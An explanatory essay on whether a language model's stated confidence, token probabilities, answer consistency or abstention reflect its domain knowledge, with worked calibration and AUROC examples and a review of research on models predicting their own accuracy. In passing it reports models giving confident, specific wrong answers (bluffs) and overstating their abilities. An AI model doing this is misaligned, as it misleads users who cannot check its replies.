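# Whether a language model's confidence or willingness to answer reflects its domain knowledge

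## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models trained to answer questions, and many people now ask them questions about medicine, law or engineering that they could not answer themselves. These people usually cannot check the reply either, so they may conclude that the model knows the field because it sounds sure, or because it answered when it could have declined.

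Published research seems both to support and to undercut that step. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported that large models could identify fairly well which of their own answers were right, and that with extra training they could partly predict which questions they would get right. Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, tested two models from early 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on about 24,000 medical questions. They found no significant correlation, across medical disciplines, between how often a model answered and how accurate its answers were. They took this to contradict the theory that a model's confidence reflects its expertise, and they cite the 2022 paper for that theory.

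The two findings conflict less directly than they seem to. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied probabilities from models not yet trained as assistants, while Avnat and colleagues counted how often two finished assistants chose the option "I do not know". Both measures are called confidence, and at least two others could also be called that. The term "knowledge" is nearly as ambiguous.

### How a model comes to hold facts and to answer questions

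A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs produce almost the same reply. At higher settings, it sometimes picks less probable tokens.

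Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token better. The model learns most of its facts in this stage, because it can better predict the next word of a pharmacology textbook if its parameters somehow hold some pharmacology. A pretrained model only continues text and does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, since quiz questions tend to follow one another in the training text.

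*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B, continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006, named George W. Bush and then went on to write about Florida politics, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the second stage, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

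Both models had the fact. The difference in manner comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate example answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A newer method rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is right, as with a maths problem. Lambert describes tuning on human preferences as largely a matter of style. A model therefore gets its tone mainly from post-training, after learning most of its facts in the earlier stage. This division is rough, since post-training also improves performance on many tasks, but it is reason enough not to judge what a model knows by its tone.

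### Domain knowledge

Researchers usually measure what a model knows by using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Many medical benchmarks reuse licensing exams. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US exam. Scores ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 89% for GPT-4o.

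Multiple choice makes grading easy, but a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among *m* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. A model that knows 60% of a four-option test would score about 70%. (Real guesses are rarely blind, because half-knowledge rules out some of the options, so the formula gives an idea of the effect and not a correction for it.)

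Domain knowledge is the share of questions in a field that a model answers correctly when it must answer all of them. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 cardiology questions, declines the rest, and gets 48 right. Its accuracy when answering, meaning correct answers divided by questions attempted, is 80%. If it gets 12 right when required to answer the other 40, its domain knowledge is 60%. The definition requires an answer to every question because the model could raise its accuracy when answering by declining more of the hard questions, without knowing any more cardiology.

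People also score higher when they can abstain. Avnat and colleagues gave 100 questions to six physicians and medical students, who averaged 82.3% when they could choose "I do not know" and 78.2% when they had to guess at those questions too. Testing whether a model's willingness to answer tracks its knowledge requires the score with forced answers, because the other score leaves out the questions the model declined.

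An exam score leaves out much of what a patient would mean by medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them to three models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Given the full text alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models for help did so in fewer than 34.5%. People left out symptoms, and models misread what people typed. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models.

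In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) compared results across 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style tests, while scores on tests modelled on clinical practice were 45–69%. The two ranges come from different tests and different models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The definition also ignores facts that a model holds but fails to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models questions such as who wrote a given book, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They trained a separate classifier to score candidate answers using the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

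Much larger models show a related gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact and checked whether they could supply it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question at the end of the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of the facts by that test, but they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when the question was worded in different ways, unless they could first write out intermediate reasoning.

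Measuring domain knowledge by a test score arguably understates the knowledge stored in a model. The score still seems the right measure for users, who can't use a fact the model never outputs. But it applies only to the model in a particular setup, with reasoning switched on or off.

### Four signals from one question

The following exam-style question serves as an example. A man with a long history of heavy drinking arrives confused and unsteady on his feet, and his eyes do not move normally. Which vitamin does he need urgently: (A) B12, (B) thiamine, (C) folate or (D) niacin? The answer is B. The procedures described below are real, but the model's replies to this question are invented.

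The simplest measure is stated confidence, the number or phrase a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for the letter of the answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 together, so the reply here might be "B" and "95". Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, first got an answer with an explanation, then showed the model the question and that answer again and asked for a score. Both methods need only a chat window. But the model generates the "95" token by token, like the rest of its text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match any quantity inside the model.

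Token probability is such a quantity. Just before the model writes the letter, it has a probability for each token, perhaps 0.88 for "B", 0.07 for "A" and little for the rest. The signal is the 0.88. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model answering in words may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and then neither probability measures how likely the answer is to be right. Lettered options avoid this problem because each is a single token.

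An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it, so it means little unless one knows the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

Few users can get this number, which chat windows do not normally show. Programmers can read it from open models, whose parameters are public, and from some commercial models through the interfaces that companies offer to developers. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither provided it. Access has, if anything, become harder since. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor quotes an error message from OpenAI's interface, "logprobs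 are not supported with reasoning models". Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities, and reasoning models are those that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for that interface, also states that the available settings differ by model. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no token probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

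With reasoning models, the probability of the answer letter might be less informative even if one could read it. Once the reasoning has concluded "so he needs thiamine", the probability of B, the letter for thiamine, is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Sampling consistency can be measured without special access to the model. A researcher asks the same question repeatedly, in fresh conversations and with the temperature above zero, and counts the answers. If 17 replies out of 20 are "B", the consistency is 0.85. When the answers are free text, a person or program must also match replies that mean the same thing, such as "thiamine" and "vitamin B1". Of the 27 confidence measures that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares for medical consultation, 13 rest on consistency, ten on token probabilities and four on the model's own statements. *Limitations of large language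 models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* uses both plain agreement and entropy, a measure of how widely the answers scatter. Bentegeac and colleagues call it impractical in a clinic to ask a question dozens of times for one estimate.

Abstention is a yes-or-no decision. To test for it, one adds an option (E), "I do not know", and sees whether the model chooses it. Any user can do this too, but a single question shows only whether the model abstains on that question. Measuring the answer rate, the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining, requires a whole set of questions, so in practice a researcher has to do it.

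These signals can conflict on the same question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. The model's failure to abstain suggested that it knew the date, but the inconsistency of its answers suggested that it did not.

### Assertive style and policy refusals

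The impression a reply makes is separate from all four signals. "Give thiamine now, before any glucose" is assertive and unhedged, but it doesn't state 100% confidence. Nobody asked for a figure, and the same model might answer "80" if somebody did. Precise details can also make a reply sound confident. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when the honest reply would have been "sometime in autumn". One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues justified a medical decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Participants in that study had ordinary conversations with a chatbot, so this person was most likely judging by the wording.

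Not every refusal is an abstention, because developers train assistants to decline certain requests regardless of the model's knowledge. An assistant that refuses to tell an anonymous user the lethal dose of a common painkiller may well have the figure, and may give it in answer to a toxicology exam question. One that replies "please see a doctor" may lack the knowledge or may be following a rule, and the wording often does not show which. If a researcher counts all such replies as abstentions, the answer rate in toxicology or psychiatry will partly measure company policy. Adding an explicit "I do not know" option to a plain exam question avoids most of this problem, though a model trained to be cautious can still choose that option when it would have answered correctly.

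## What it would mean for confidence to reflect knowledge

Even after a researcher has picked one of the four signals and excluded policy refusals from it, "confidence reflects knowledge" could mean three things. Within a field such as toxicology, it could mean that the model is more confident on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Across fields, it could mean that the model is more confident in fields it knows more about. Across models, it could mean that more knowledgeable models are more confident.

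Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer or check it mostly needs the within-field claim. A hospital deciding whether to use a model for toxicology needs the across-fields claim. The across-models claim would help someone choose between two chatbots by how sure they sound. The medical studies differ in which of these claims they address. Bentegeac and colleagues compared right with wrong answers, Avnat and colleagues compared disciplines, and Boie and colleagues compared both specialties and models.

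### Calibration

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual score for this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by their confidence. In each bin *m* the researcher takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

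ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in the bin and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with the same number of answers in each, while Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, used ten bins of equal width. Dai and Wang point out that equal-width bins can be almost empty when a model uses few confidence values. For each of their six main models, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of the replies.

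The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* in an answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into three parts. Calibration error raises the score, as does a term that depends only on the model's overall accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right. The third part, resolution, lowers the score and grows as accuracy differs more between confidence levels. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by getting more questions right, without getting better at telling which of its answers are right.

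### Discrimination and rank order

Discrimination is about order and ignores level. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. That confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, yet it is badly calibrated, because answers at 99% are never right. (The terms are not stable in the literature. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for what is here called discrimination.)

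The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easier to understand as a count over pairs than as an area. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. With *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones there are *R* × *W* pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in *H* of them and the two tie in *T*, then

AUROC = (*H* + *T*/2) / (*R* × *W*)

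Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the same amount to every confidence score leaves the AUROC unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so AUROC cannot detect overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing a model more worked examples before it judged its own answers improved its calibration more than its AUROC.

To compare fields, one ranks them by the model's mean confidence and again by its accuracy, and computes the rank correlation. With *F* fields, no ties, and *d* for the difference between a field's two ranks, Spearman's version is

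ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*F*³ − *F*)

Rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree and −1 if one reverses the other. Ranking models instead of fields tests the across-models claim. Rank correlation needs a fair number of fields, since with two it can only be 1 or −1, and even six is few. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, ran the model GLM-5 twice and compared how six subject groups ranked by AUROC in the two runs. The correlation was 0.77, and chance alone would produce one that strong about 7% of the time.

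AUROC computed within one field tests the within-field claim, and rank correlation tests the other two. ECE tests none of them directly, although a low ECE in every field has implications for the across-fields claim. The Brier score mixes level and order, so it is a poor test of any single claim.

### Two fields, worked through

Suppose a model takes a test and correctly answers 90 of 100 anatomy questions and 50 of 100 toxicology questions. The table shows the value of each measure if the model is equally confident in every answer within a field.

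| Confidence in anatomy / toxicology | Pooled ECE | ECE in each field | Pooled Brier score | Pooled AUROC | AUROC in each field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 95% / 75% | 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 90% / 50% | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

If confidence is always 70%, all 200 answers fall into one bin. Of these, 140 (70%) are right, so the pooled ECE is zero. But the same confidence is 20 points too low in anatomy and 20 points too high in toxicology.

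Confidences of 95% and 75% rank the two fields correctly but are too high in both. Their pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is higher than that of the constant confidence, even though a user would learn more from them about where the model is strong.

The decent-looking pooled AUROC of 0.74 comes entirely from the difference in confidence between anatomy and toxicology. The 140 right and 60 wrong answers make 8,400 pairs. In 4,500 of them, the right answer comes from anatomy and the wrong one from toxicology, so the right one has the higher confidence. In 500, the reverse is true. The remaining 3,400 pairs each come from a single field and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74. Within either field every pair ties, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A toxicologist who sees "75%" beside every answer gets no help in deciding which ones to check. The across-fields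 claim therefore doesn't imply the within-field claim.

A model can also give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones within each field, yet be more confident in the field where it has less knowledge. Suppose the model gives 70% to right answers and 60% to wrong ones in anatomy, but 95% and 85% in toxicology. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in each field, but mean confidence is 69% in anatomy and 90% in toxicology, where the model has less knowledge. Pooling the two fields gives an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

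A milder version of this appeared in real models. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B had better discrimination and calibration on individual answers than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but the ranking of tasks by its confidence matched the ranking by its accuracy less closely. The comparison covered only seven tasks, so a few tasks changing rank could explain the difference.

The arithmetic behind these examples is general. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

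pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups)

The weight λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the two-field example, it is 3,400 out of 8,400, or about 40%. It shrinks as the number of groups rises, and with 20 specialties of equal size and accuracy it is 5%. A pooled AUROC over a broad medical exam is therefore based almost entirely on comparisons between answers from different specialties.

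Pooling distorts the AUROC more when the groups differ more in difficulty. Bulut reconstructed a published method for predicting, from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, whether it will solve a maths problem. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, about chance, because the method had detected which problems were easy. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.799 for a certainty measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.583 within questions. Both works group answers by single question, and questions differ in difficulty far more than whole medical specialties do, so pooling over specialties probably distorts the AUROC less.

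Cacioli's data are closer to the case of fields. They cover the stated confidence of 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects, sorted into six groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a pooled AUROC of 0.71, but its AUROC ranged from 0.49 on natural science to 0.89 on applied and professional subjects. This was the widest range of any model, but it came from an incomplete run, and the profiles of single models mostly did not reproduce when Cacioli split the questions in half. In the averages over all 33 models, which are more reliable, being good at a subject did not go together with being able to tell right answers from wrong ones in it. The applied group had the lowest mean accuracy, 83%, and the highest mean AUROC, 0.75.

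### Calibration in every field

The last row of the table, 90% and 50%, has no calibration error in either field, and its mean confidence equals accuracy in both. The equality always holds for a model calibrated in every field. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove it as a step in an argument about scores that courts use to predict reoffending. Take all the answers in one field that have confidence *v*, and call their number *n*. If the model is calibrated in that field, *v* × *n* of them are right. But *v* × *n* is also the sum of their confidences. Adding up over all values of *v*, the total confidence in the field equals the number of right answers. Dividing both by the number of questions gives

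mean confidence in the field = accuracy in the field

So if a model is calibrated in every field, its mean confidence must rank the fields correctly. The across-fields claim therefore follows from calibration, but the within-field claim does not, as the 0.50s in the table show. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with weather. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain for every day in one city and 20% for every day in another, and it then rains on 80% of days in the first city and 20% in the second. Both forecasts are calibrated, but neither distinguishes the rainy days from the dry ones within a city.

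A model can be miscalibrated even when its average confidence equals its accuracy. If a model gives 100% confidence to half its anatomy answers and 80% to the rest, and is right on 90% of each half, its average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

If the model is calibrated only on the pooled test, the equality holds only for the test as a whole. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, give a small example in which every answer has 80% confidence and 80% are right overall, but accuracy is 65% in one group and 95% in the other. Pooled calibration can even hide a reversed order. Suppose the model from the two-field example uses only two confidence levels:

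| | Right at 80% confidence | Right at 60% confidence | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 40 of 40 | 50 of 60 | 68% | 90% |
| Toxicology | 40 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 72% | 50% |
| Both | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70% | 70% |

This model does well on the two measures that papers report most often, with a pooled ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.72 in anatomy and 0.70 in toxicology. However, it is more confident in the field where it gets half the questions wrong.

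Real models also get the overall level right while missing the differences between fields. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in each of 20 MMLU subjects, then separated the error in overall level from the error in the pattern across subjects. Llama-3-8B's estimates were less than three points too low on average, but after correcting for that, they were still off by 26 points per subject. Some of this error is noise, because each accuracy figure came from a session of 50 questions, or two or three per subject. But in a separate test on new questions, the models' estimates by subject predicted performance better than a single overall accuracy figure in only one of six set-ups.

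Whether a model is calibrated also depends on how its questions are divided into fields. A model calibrated in toxicology as a whole may be overconfident about antidotes and underconfident about symptoms. Finer divisions don't solve this. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated on the group consisting only of its mistakes. A researcher therefore has to choose a division and limit the conclusion to it, and the customary division may not be the most informative. In Cacioli's data, subjects from the same group were no more alike in their AUROCs than subjects from different groups.

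### Comparing one model with another

Comparing confidence across models is the weakest test of whether a model's confidence reflects knowledge about itself, because models may use the confidence scale differently. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and those answers were right more often, at 85%. Qwen3-30B, the least accurate of the six models, also gave 100 more often than any other figure.

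The self-estimates that Yin and colleagues collected differ much more. Mistral-7B answered 42% of questions correctly but estimated its accuracy at about 62%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% correctly but gave a much lower estimate than the weaker model, about 25%.

Subtracting 20 points from every confidence a model gives (supposing none falls below zero) changes neither its AUROC in any field nor the order of its fields by confidence, but it may move the model from the most confident in a comparison to the least. A set of models could therefore satisfy the within-field and across-fields claims perfectly and still fail the across-models claim. Models could also satisfy the across-models claim alone. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always gives 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 70%. The more knowledgeable model is more confident, but each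 model gives the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, and its developers could have set that figure themselves. Boie and colleagues caution that the differences between model families in their own comparison may partly be differences in how models express confidence.

If every model were calibrated on the same test, each model's mean confidence would equal its accuracy, so ranking the models by confidence would also rank them by accuracy. That ranking would add no evidence of self-knowledge beyond the calibration itself.

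Whether more capable models discriminate better is a separate question from the across-models claim, though the two are easily confused. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of completing a task. Newer and larger models generally did not discriminate better, though Claude models showed an upward trend. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of 0.48 between capability and the accuracy of models' reports about themselves, but with only twelve model entries this could easily be chance.

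Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret. Servajean and Servajean argue that a model which finds a task easier also has more information on which to base its confidence, so its AUROC may be higher for that reason alone. For tasks with two possible answers, they recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology. It expresses how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the same units as task performance, so one can divide it by task performance. They add that recent work disputes whether this ratio is fully independent of task performance.

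## The argument that confidence should track knowledge

The case for treating a model's confidence as a sign of its knowledge begins with how developers train models. Most of its experimental support comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Pretraining scores a model's predictions by log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.
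2. When an answer is a single lettered option, its token probability is the model's probability that the option is right.
3. A model can judge whether an answer it has produced is right.
4. A model can predict, before answering, whether it will get a question right.
5. All this survives post-training and carries over to new fields.

If all five premises held, a user could take an assistant's confidence in toxicology as evidence of its knowledge of the subject. The premise about log loss has the strongest support. The last premise has the weakest, though it matters most to people who use finished assistants.

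### Log loss and true probabilities

Log loss is the penalty that pretraining applies to each prediction. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a phrase in the training text continues with "yes" a share *p* of the time and with "no" otherwise, and that the model gives "yes" the probability *q*. Its average loss is

L(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

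and the slope of this curve is

dL/d*q* = (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the loss is lowest at *q* = *p*. If *p* is 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at *q* = 0.7, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9, and it rises to 1.39 at 0.99 because the near-certain answer is still wrong 30% of the time.

A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the Brier score is also proper. A rule that gives one point whenever the most probable token is right is not proper, because it gives the same score to a *q* of 0.51 and a *q* of 0.99.

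The calculation describes an ideal model, which real training does not reach. Kalai and colleagues argue that a weaker condition is enough. One could multiply the probabilities of all texts that a model rates above some threshold by a common factor. If the model gives those texts too much or too little probability overall, a factor slightly different from 1 would reduce the loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so it should remove any large mismatch.

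Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger version in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model is calibrated exactly when no rule such as "wherever confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%" would reduce its loss. They then had to assume that pretraining finds every such correction that is easy for the model to learn. More than 650 experiments on trivia and maths questions largely supported this assumption. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters.

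The *p* in the calculation is how often the training text continues in a certain way, and text can repeat a mistake. Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not separate the truth from what people say. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. But the 2022 models were well calibrated on it when they could see the answer options, so the format may matter.

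The other problem is that a model can be calibrated without knowledge. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text the same probability passes their calibration test without any knowledge of the language. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models answering directly. Kadavath and colleagues also found no such correlation across the tasks of BIG Bench, a large and varied collection, although their larger models were better calibrated than their smaller ones in almost all cases.

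A calibrated base model will produce falsehoods at a predictable rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an early proof, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the result. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors are consistent with the argument that confidence should track knowledge, which requires only that confidence be low where accuracy is low.

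For confidence to track domain knowledge, a model must be calibrated in each field separately, but pretraining minimises average loss over all text. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning must hold within each test set, which they find plausible if the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. General pharmacology probably meets that condition, but a rare subspecialty might not.

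### From a letter to an answer

The largest models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated on BIG Bench, MMLU and several harder tests when the answer options were lettered. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's original format, where a model has to write out the chosen option in full. Putting five worked examples before each question improved calibration.

But a letter's probability only shows how likely that option is relative to the others on the list. In the thiamine question, 0.88 for "B" means thiamine looks much more likely than B12, folate or niacin. If thiamine were not on the list, the probabilities of the letters would still add up to about 1, so a wrong vitamin could get a high probability.

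Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell substantially. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it twenty worked examples did not fix this. The models did better when they saw one option at a time and labeled it true or false. The largest was then well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. Medical researchers have since run tests like the first one, with the right answer missing.

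Most real questions are not multiple choice. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the idea to free text by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the largest group's share as the confidence, a form of sampling consistency. Their theory implies that this confidence will be calibrated only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before writing the first word. To test this, they trained a small add-on to predict that distribution from the question alone. The models for which the add-on succeeded were also better calibrated.

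Step-by-step reasoning breaks the condition, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The theory behind good calibration therefore does not predict whether reasoning models will be well calibrated. On school maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

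### Judging an answer already given

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(True) to test whether a model can judge its own answers. The model first answers a question. It then receives a new prompt that contains the question and its answer, and is asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "A". The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, computer code and missing words in stories.

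The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. The gap grew with model size, which suggests that models' ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them further improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with code and maths problems.

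P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers when the model saw no worked examples, but it was reasonably calibrated with twenty. The examples came from the same test, so the model had seen twenty similar questions, with correct verdicts on their answers, before it judged its own answer. Someone asking a chatbot a question doesn't supply such examples.

Models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of weaker models. This would be expected if the same false belief causes both the mistake and the failure to catch it. A model that has learned the wrong antidote for a poison may well give that antidote as its answer and then assign it a high P(True).

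Kadavath and colleagues note that P(True) evaluates a proposed answer to a question about the world. The model has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote that answer. P(True) therefore uses the model's domain knowledge a second time, and the model can score well without knowing anything about itself.

### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", comes closer to self-knowledge because it uses only the question. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model and trained the whole system to predict the labels. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

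The table shows results on other tasks for a 52-billion-parameter classifier trained on trivia alone and for one trained on trivia, arithmetic, code and LAMBADA, a test of filling in missing words in stories. Neither classifier saw any of the school maths problems in training.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
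| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python code | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia carried over to every other task, but very unevenly. The arithmetic score was high, at 0.928, but a classifier could probably do well just from the size of the numbers, since the set ran from one-digit sums to five-digit additions and three-digit multiplications. On LAMBADA, the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would give, because the classifier gave low scores throughout, including to the many questions the model could answer. Training on all four tasks fixed this and raised the AUROC on school maths from 0.624 to 0.752, though it turned underconfidence on school maths into overconfidence.

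P(IK) rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question about which state had set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

P(IK) could reflect what a particular model knows or how hard a question is for any model. To distinguish these, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with similar ability but different pretraining data, on questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. These differences of about 0.06 are evidence that P(IK) reflects something specific to each model, but they are small, and P(IK) may mostly reflect general difficulty. If so, it would still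 help a user decide which answers to check, since models are more likely to get hard questions wrong, but it wouldn't help them decide which model to ask.

This premise is also weaker than it sounds because the experiments show only that researchers can train a model to predict its own success, given thousands of questions with known answers. An ordinary chatbot may not make such a prediction or act on it.

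### What post-training changes

All the results so far concern base models, but people mostly use assistants. Kadavath and colleagues ran one quick experiment on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

A temperature of 2.5 raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two options at 99% and 1% become 86% and 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so in that model the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without reordering them. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

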